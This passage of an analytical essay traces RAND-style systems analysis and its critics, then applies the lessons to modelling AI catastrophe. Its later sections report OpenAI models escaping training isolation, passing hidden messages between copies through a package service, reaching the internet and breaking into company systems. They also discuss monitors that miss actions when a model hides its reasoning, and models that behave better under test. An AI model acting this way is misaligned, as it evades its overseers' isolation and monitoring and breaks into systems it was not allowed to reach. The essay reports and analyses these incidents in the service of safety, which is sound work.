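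Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, thought that analysts doing such work were entering politics without admitting it. Wildavsky (1967), in *PPBS*, distinguished pure efficiency, in which a technician finds the cheapest way to meet a fixed objective, from mixed efficiency, in which the analyst changes the objective to suit the money available. The oil study shows how easily this happens. By putting a price on each job, Enthoven and Hitch were in effect advising the government on whether those jobs were worth saving in this way. They also chose what to count. The official reason for oil import limits was national security, but in Enthoven's account the comparison put no price on dependence on foreign oil, which became a serious worry after the Arab embargo of 1973.

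One reply to Wildavsky is that the import limits were political with or without the calculation. If nobody had done it, the coal producers could have presented the limits as a way of helping poor miners, and nobody would have known what the help cost or who was paying. People who knew the figure could still argue that the jobs were worth the cost. This is a good defense of publishing the figure, as long as the people who use it also know what it leaves out.

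Wildavsky's other argument, that nobody knew how to carry out PPBS, was harder to answer. The system required an agency to sort everything it did into programs by purpose, but many activities serve several purposes. A school lunch program feeds children, helps poor families and uses up surplus crops. An agency that files it under farm support will compare it with grain storage, and one that files it under health will compare it with clinics. Either choice favors some constituents over others. The agencies also had to sort all their programs at once, with few trained people, whereas the Pentagon's analysts could draw on a decade of work at RAND on a small number of problems. Many agencies responded by filling in the forms and then making their budgets as before.

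In a 1969 article, Wildavsky wrote that he wanted to rescue policy analysis from PPBS. He thought a few good studies of questions on which officials were ready to act would be worth more than a system that demanded analysis of everything. Work at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare provides some support for this view. William Gorham, who had worked at RAND and then for McNamara, ran the department's analysis office, and his staff compared ways of preventing deaths. They estimated that persuading people to wear seat belts would cost less than $100 per life saved, while a program against colon and rectal cancer would cost more than $40,000. The exact figures were doubtful, but the difference was too large to ignore.

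Ida Hoos, a sociologist at Berkeley, was more skeptical. In *Systems Analysis in Public Policy* (1972) she examined aerospace companies' use of the method in civilian government. In the mid-1960s California had paid four of them about $100,000 each to study crime, transportation, waste and the state's handling of information. The engineers knew little about these subjects, concentrated on what they could measure, and often recommended collecting more data and doing more systems analysis. Hoos thought this was typical, because a company that defines a social problem as a system can leave out whatever doesn't fit and still call the study comprehensive.

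Her cases are good evidence against hiring missile engineers to study crime, but weaker evidence against HEW's disease studies. Analysts in those studies had death records and a fairly clear aim that everyone shared, such as preventing deaths from cancer. Officials agreed much less about what a prison or a welfare office was for, and a cost comparison could hide that disagreement.

James Schlesinger, a RAND economist who later became Secretary of Defense, complained in *Systems Analysis and the Political Process* (1967) that Congress and others had wasted far too much attention on whether the method was desirable in theory. He thought it more useful to ask how it worked in a highly politicized setting. Wildavsky and Hoos were asking much the same question, and the answer outside the Pentagon was usually that it worked badly.

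### The moral and scientific case against the strategists

Other critics thought the trouble had begun at RAND, before anyone applied the method to budgets. Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician who had worked on game theory, argued in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) that nuclear strategists had trained themselves to ask only how to gain an advantage over an opponent. He used the prisoner's dilemma to show where this could lead. Suppose, with invented values, that disarmament by both countries is worth 5 to each and an arms race is worth 1. If only one country arms, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by arming whatever the other does, getting 6 instead of 5 or 1 instead of 0. But if both arm, each gets 1 when it could have had 5. Rapoport concluded that people could escape such traps only if they considered trust and conscience, which the strategists had excluded.

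This criticism fits some strategists better than others. In Schelling's model of surprise attack, governments went to war because they feared being attacked first, rather than because they were tempted by what they could gain. A government in that position can follow its own interest and still avoid war if it convinces the other side that it will wait. Rapoport and Schelling could therefore do the same mathematics and recommend different policies, because they disagreed about what the two governments wanted. Game theory could not settle that disagreement, and RAND's basing study did not depend on game theory.

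Rapoport also objected to assigning probabilities to nuclear war, when there were no past cases to base them on, and to the calm with which strategists discussed millions of deaths. Kahn had a fair answer to the second objection, since refusing to count the dead does not save anybody. But Rapoport worried about what years of counting do to people, and whether a plan that looks manageable on paper becomes easier to carry out, and the calculations provide no evidence on either question.

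Philip Green, a political scientist, focused on the claim that systems analysis had scientific authority. In *Deadly Logic* (1966) he argued that deterrence theorists presented political opinions, especially about Soviet aggressiveness, as the results of a neutral technique. RAND's own writers conceded much of this. Quade and Boucher list among the limits of systems analysis that it falls short of scientific research, and Perry quotes Enthoven's view that an analysis can be honest but not independent of values. These admissions answer Green's objection only if they reach the people who use the results. A secretary of defense who reads a table of Soviet deaths per warhead, of the kind used to support assured destruction, won't know the analyst's doubts unless someone tells him.

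Kaplan later made the related charge that the strategists were theorists who calculated a great deal from very little data. Li's history thesis, *Realistically imagining the unimaginable* (2018), defends William Kaufmann, the RAND analyst who briefed McNamara on sparing cities. In 1956 Kaufmann warned that attitudes based on prewar estimates could change very rapidly once fighting began, and he preferred to spend money on conventional forces. His example shows that an analyst could use the method without believing it predicted how a nuclear war would go.

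### Vietnam

Many people came to see the Vietnam War as the final proof that McNamara's methods failed. The military command in Saigon reported progress in numbers, above all the count of enemy dead, but the United States did not win. McNamara never disowned the practice. He granted in his memoir, *In Retrospect*, that nobody can quantify honor or beauty, but held that "things you can count, you ought to count," including deaths in a war of attrition.

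The counts of enemy dead came from the armed forces. General William Westmoreland, who commanded American troops in Vietnam, hoped to reach a "crossover point" at which the enemy was losing people faster than it could replace them. This gave units a reason to exaggerate, and many did. But War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* puts the error in the overall totals at no more than 15 or 20 percent and says the main fault lay in the strategy. Some enemy soldiers died where nobody could count them, which would have offset part of the exaggeration.

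A more accurate count would not have made the strategy work, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the enemy can replace 150,000 people a year and is losing 100,000. If American commanders decide when the two sides fight, 50 percent more operations might raise the losses to 150,000. If the enemy decides, it can fight less whenever its losses approach that level, and American troops sent on the extra operations will mostly find empty jungle.

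Enthoven's office investigated which of these was true. From January 1967 it published its studies in a regular report. Thayer (1975) collected them in the twelve volumes of *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972*. For a May 1967 article, the analysts classified 56 firefights from the previous year, using detailed narratives compiled for the armed services.

| How the fight began | Number |
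|---|---|
| Enemy attacked troops as they landed | 7 |
| Enemy attacked a defended American position | 17 |
| Enemy ambushed or surrounded a moving unit | 13 |
| Americans ran into a dug-in enemy by surprise | 7 |
| Americans attacked a dug-in enemy they knew about | 3 |
| Americans ambushed a moving enemy unit | 5 |
| Both sides were surprised | 4 |

The enemy had the advantage of surprise in the first four groups, which make up 44 of the 56 fights (79 percent). The analysts concluded that the enemy could avoid combat if its losses became too high, and that a strategy of attrition could not succeed without a change in American tactics.

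They also looked at official reports on 77 operations and classified enemy casualties by which side had sought the fight. Of those they could classify, 62 percent occurred in fights the enemy had sought. This figure is much less secure. It covers only about a third of the 9,458 casualties in those reports, because most of the narratives were too vague. Depending on the unexplained cases, the true share could be anywhere from 21 to 83 percent. The firefights were not a random sample either. But an independent Army study of different battles found that the enemy had started 88 percent of them, which makes the general conclusion fairly convincing.

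In a statistical test in September 1968, the office found that deaths on both sides rose and fell with the number of enemy attacks, which accounted for about 85 percent of the variation. Deaths had little or no relation to the number of allied operations. A few months of very heavy fighting early that year could have produced much of this pattern, and the analysts called the statistics tentative on their own. They added that the enemy could sustain its early 1968 rate of losses for at least three more years.

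The command in Saigon was much more hopeful than the systems analysts. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 c*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, quotes the command's assessment from the end of 1967, which described steady progress and an enemy losing control of large parts of the population. The enemy's Tet offensive began a month later. The analysts had used numbers to challenge the official account, and their report printed the Army's rebuttals alongside their own work. Some readers complained that the report left distorted impressions and that its wide circulation made it look like McNamara's own view.

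Enthoven and Smith said their office had little part in the major decisions about the Vietnam War and that the Joint Chiefs dismissed its informal studies. They are mostly right about strategy but less convincing about the running of the war, because the office also helped manage troops and supplies.

A chronology in *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 a* shows Enthoven handling the Army's changes to the troop deployment plan in 1966. He also flew to Hawaii about once a month that year to review how many bombs the war needed. In May 1967 he advised McNamara that sending more troops would do little to increase enemy losses. The office's skepticism came late, when the United States already had more than 400,000 troops in Vietnam, and it was more about methods than about the war itself. When Johnson asked a group of young officials in about 1967 why intellectuals disliked him, Enthoven answered that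 the cause was Vietnam and that the president should explain the war better.

### What ended and what lasted

Melvin Laird, who became Secretary of Defense in 1969, let the services and the Joint Chiefs propose forces within a budget limit, and had the systems analysis office review their proposals instead of writing its own. By 1975 the office had been renamed Program Analysis and Evaluation. In June 1971 the White House budget office told civilian agencies that they no longer had to submit the documents PPBS required, which ended the system outside the Defense Department.

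The Pentagon kept PPBS and added "execution" to its name in 2003. In 2024, more than sixty years after Hitch introduced the system, a commission created by Congress recommended replacing it. Cost comparison also spread to regulation. In 1981 President Reagan ordered agencies to show that the benefits of major new rules outweighed their costs, and later presidents kept versions of the requirement. RAND was only partly responsible for this, because federal engineers had been weighing the costs and benefits of dams since the 1930s.

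Laird's change addressed much of White's and Rickover's complaint but kept the calculations, which suggests that they had objected largely to who was in charge. Radin notes in *The Evolution of the Policy Analysis Field* that in the early years of PPBS, people assumed analysts would work at the top of an organization and serve its leaders. That arrangement left Mundt with nobody to check the figures. Congress created the Congressional Budget Office in 1974, and its first director, Alice Rivlin, had run HEW's analysis office under Johnson.

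Competition between analysts does less to answer the objections of Wildavsky, Hoos and Green. Any analyst has to choose what to count, and some things are much easier to measure than others. A second office may notice a value the first ignored, but it can't correct an omission both inherited. RAND, the services and Enthoven's staff argued about nuclear forces throughout the 1960s, but they all used damage estimates that largely left out fire.

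## What does this precedent show about modeling AI catastrophe?

The RAND precedent supports using explicit models to find weak safeguards and compare remedies. It gives much less support to estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is, because RAND could measure most of the physical quantities in its calculations, while AI analysts have no comparable measurements for the steps that matter most. Writers who compare AI with nuclear weapons have mostly focused on lessons about treaties, inspections and deterrence.

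### What AI authors have taken from the nuclear age

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of the lessons are warnings. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that Soviet spies penetrated even Los Alamos, so AI developers should not delay safety work in the hope of keeping a long secret lead. A 2025 RAND paper led by Benjamin Boudreaux examined the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance, and Boudreaux expects rivals to see any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead the same way. Jeffrey Ding studied how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with its rivals, and asked whether countries could share something for AI like the coded locks on nuclear weapons. Sharing more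 complex devices requires each side to reveal more, and so takes more trust.

Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear weapons is useful even though the technologies differ greatly, because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. She is right. For example, inspectors can weigh uranium but cannot easily count copies of a program, which is useful to know when designing an inspectorate. But she included only works that set out to draw lessons, so her review cannot show how often the comparison misleads people. There has also been only one nuclear age, and nobody can rerun it to find out which policies mattered.

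In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang invoke Herman Kahn, writing that a strategy for AI vastly better than humans at nearly everything requires "thinking about the unthinkable." They borrow his willingness to discuss terrible outcomes, but not his methods of calculation. Their main proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), adapts mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that tried to gain a monopoly on such AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by hacking it or even by attacking its data centers.

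MAIM reverses the basing study's advice. Wohlstetter wanted each side's forces to be hard to destroy, whereas MAIM works only while data centers are easy to sabotage. It is closer to McNamara's proposal to limit missile defenses, which would have left both countries' cities exposed. But under nuclear deterrence a country threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM it threatens to attack before its rival has finished its project. A government that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its work or hurry, much as governments in Schelling's model have a reason to strike first. Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge that the arrangement could need care, and suggest clear warnings before each escalation, more openness about data centers, and building them far from cities.

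Wohlstetter's list of hurdles is a good test of the sabotage proposal. A rival has to notice the project in time, decide to act, and do enough damage. If each step had a 70 percent chance of success, a figure invented for illustration, the sabotage would succeed only about 34 percent of the time.

RAND's recent work on AI uses several methods. In *The Ecology of AI Risk* (2026), Geist, Meyer and colleagues derived three indicators of risk from models of populations and ecosystems. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and two RAND colleagues worked more like the 1950s analysts who worked out how the Soviets might attack SAC, starting from what an attacker would have to do. They asked how an AI system might try to kill everyone with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate warming of the climate, and what abilities it would need. They thought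 some people would survive even a war that used every existing warhead, but they could not rule out extinction by the other two routes.

Others have been more interested in RAND as an organization, and their questions don't depend on whether the basing calculations were right. In ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, the interviewer discusses Wohlstetter with RAND's president, Jason Matheny, while asking how RAND produced so many original ideas. In a June 2023 interview, ChinaTalk also asked how RAND was continuing its tradition of inventing methods, given today's existential risks.

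### The case for calculating anyway

The strongest argument this precedent offers for modeling AI catastrophe is that RAND also had no track record to work from, yet its analysts found a danger that experienced officers had missed. They found it by asking what a Soviet planner would do if he mainly wanted to destroy the Strategic Air Command.

An AI developer can ask what a model would do if its main goal were to escape the computer system where it was being trained. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had good reason to ask this after July 2026. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news account 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet during an internal test of hacking ability. They then broke into some of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

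The models used an internal service that supplied software packages. Copies of the model that were supposed to be isolated from one another left each other messages as files on the service, and they also used it to reach the internet. One faulty service had broken both the barrier between copies and the barrier to the internet, much as a single crash might both arm a bomb and power its firing system.

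Listing every service the models could write to might have revealed this danger in advance, but OpenAI learned of the weakness from the July incident, which came to light when the service became unstable and stopped. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot." In one respect, Iklé's study of nuclear accidents is a closer precedent than the basing study, because AI developers have small failures to learn from, whereas Wohlstetter's group had no small atomic attacks on airfields to study.

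### Where the measurements run out

RAND's analysts could get a bomb's effects from weapons tests, a B-47's range from flights, and gaps in radar coverage from maps. They had to guess at Soviet plans and future weapons, but much of their model had a physical basis. A model of AI catastrophe, by contrast, has to include steps such as whether a system will seek power and whether people could take that power back.

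A 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is one of the most explicit attempts to model AI catastrophe. He estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 in six steps, each assuming that the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI systems that plan and act | 65 percent |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80 percent |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones | 40 percent |
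| Some unsafe systems seek power in damaging ways | 65 percent |
| This grows until people have permanently lost power | 40 percent |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95 percent |

Multiplying Carlsmith's estimates for each step gives about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. If every estimate were a quarter lower, the result would be less than 1 percent. Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10 percent. Evidence has accumulated on the first two steps, since companies are building systems that plan and act. The fifth step, in which AI systems take power from humanity, has no test comparable to exploding a bomb near parked aircraft, because an analyst can learn little about a system that could take power by studying one that cannot.

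The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters have no similar past events to count and no well-tested theory to work from, so they rely on personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median forecaster with a strong record on other questions gave it a 0.38 percent chance. Months of discussion did little to narrow the difference.

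Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the totals is sound, but many decisions do not require an accurate total. Suppose a safeguard would remove a tenth of the risk. By the specialists' estimate of 3 percent, it would reduce the chance of extinction by about 1 in 330, and by the other group's estimate of 0.38 percent, by about 1 in 2,600. A government willing to pay for the safeguard to get a reduction of 1 in 10,000 would buy it in either case. Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this argument, since they favor policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. But the difference between 0.38 and 3 percent could determine whether a measure as costly as halting AI development for decades is worthwhile.

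Carlsmith's steps also help locate disagreements. Someone who thinks people would almost always regain control can accept his first four estimates but reject the fifth, and with it the total. Rathjens and Wohlstetter located their disagreement over missile silos in the same way, but they could then look up a silo's official hardness, whereas people who disagree about Carlsmith's fifth step have nothing similar to consult.

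### OpenAI's safety cases

Some developers are trying to make a more limited argument, called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. Companies in dangerous industries have long used safety cases.

OpenAI wants to apply the idea while it is still training a model. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and feedback. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an aspiration. It acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

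OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the protections that such a case would have to defend. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model has to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, inside isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
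| Internal deployment | Employees, in their ordinary work | The model's own training, filters that block dangerous actions, monitoring |
| External deployment | The public | The model's own training, filters, investigation after the fact |

OpenAI isolates models during research because it thinks it cannot yet rely on training alone to prevent harm. Internal deployment is a large step because the model can then reach the internet, employees' messages and the company's source code.

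A systems analysis compares alternatives, as Wohlstetter's group did with basing systems, while a safety case asks whether one planned activity is safe enough. A company could make a good safety case for a training run without considering whether a smaller run, or the same run six months later, would be much safer with little loss. Judging what is "acceptably" safe also raises a criterion problem, because the developer gains most from going ahead while other people bear much of the risk.

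### Parts that can be measured

Parts of OpenAI's argument are about as measurable as anything in the basing study. On September 20, 2026, a model in training used a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. Staff stopped the work two and a half hours later.

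RAND had similarly timed the steps between a radar sighting and SAC's order to evacuate, and had recommended making the order automatic. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. It can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The time it takes to notice a problem matters more, and in September that was up to 15 minutes. A false alarm wastes some of OpenAI's computing time, so OpenAI can stop a job more readily than SAC could launch its bombers.

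How the next AI model will behave is much harder to measure than a bomb's lethal radius against aircraft. A capable model may notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes safety as often "harder to measure" than abilities such as solving math problems, and calls insights from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones.

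Monitoring can suffer from a similar problem. OpenAI has found that a model is easier to monitor when it writes out its intention to cheat in its reasoning. Suppose monitors catch 99 percent of dangerous actions when a model writes out its plans and 50 percent when it doesn't. Testers who see only cases with written plans will expect the monitors to miss 1 percent. If a tenth of the dangerous actions in later use come without written plans, the monitors will miss nearly 6 percent. Tests of a single copy of a model might also fail to reveal what thousands of copies could do together. OpenAI once set 10,000 copies to work together on a famous mathematics problem.

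### Rankings that depend on the unknown

Ground refueling stayed the cheapest system when RAND changed its assumptions about the number of Soviet bombs, the type of bomber and the quality of American forecasts. Conclusions about the large strategic choices on AI depend more on the assumptions behind them.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines whether a country should hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people at every mental task. It first presents the case for racing as a game between two countries. Each gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of these values matters, and it makes racing the better choice for each country whatever the other does.

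They reject that order because racing would raise the risk of catastrophe for everyone, including the winner. A small extension of the game shows how much depends on the size of that risk. Suppose each country that races imposes an expected loss of r on both. If r is below 1, racing is still always better, and if r is above 2, it is always worse. Between those limits, a country should hold back as long as:

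chance that the other country races < r − 1

At an r of 1.5, a side should race only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to race. At 1.2, a 20 percent chance is enough. Fear of the other side then drives the decision, as in Schelling's model of surprise attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly allow that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such an opponent is unlikely and expect that cooperation and deterrence could influence the opponent's choice. Their conclusion may well be right, but it depends on a judgment about r, and experts disagree most about the risk estimates needed to make that judgment.

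Smaller choices often depend less on exact assumptions. Keeping a model off the internet during training reduces the danger of escape whether that danger is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000, although it may not be worth doing at the lower figure. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) applies something like a sensitivity test to a whole country. Four scenarios vary the costs of AI accidents and failures to see how the net benefits of AI change. Jackson concludes that even a modest advantage in resilience could compound into a decisive one. If two economies of equal size would otherwise grow at 3 percent a year, and accidents reduce one's growth by half a percentage point, it will be about 9 percent smaller than the other after 20 years. These scenarios cover accidents from which a country recovers, so they are not much help in modeling an irreversible catastrophe.

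### Who can check the data

RAND's figures were secret, so few people outside the government could check them, but a committee of skeptical Air Force officers did. RAND later received inflated missile estimates that it had no way to check.

AI companies hold most of the data on their own models and write the safety arguments, but outsiders can compare what the companies promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework can score well even if the monitors it describes work badly, because a reader cannot tell from the framework how well they work.

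That requires access to the company's systems. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigations of OpenAI's July incident. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This is better than asking the public to trust a summary, and in some ways better than RAND's position, because several groups with different methods may notice different faults. But these assessors depend on OpenAI for access, whereas the Air Force officers who checked RAND's work did not depend on RAND for access and had a strong professional interest in finding the work wrong.

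### What the remedy costs

RAND's 1956 protection program was cheap enough to be worth buying even for an official who thought a Soviet attack unlikely. OpenAI's precautions, by contrast, have slowed it down in a competitive business. 日本時事新聞 reports that by August 2026 OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest model it planned to release. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), it also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 while it investigated the second escape.

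Such costs are small compared with even a modest chance of disaster, but competition makes them harder to accept. Protecting bombers made the United States stronger against the Soviet Union, so the Air Force had a selfish reason to do it. A company that stops training for two weeks may lose customers to a competitor that keeps training, and most of the people it protects are not its customers or shareholders. A law requiring every developer to take the same precautions would remove that disadvantage within one country. It would not bind developers abroad, and a government worried about them would again have to guess how likely they were to race.
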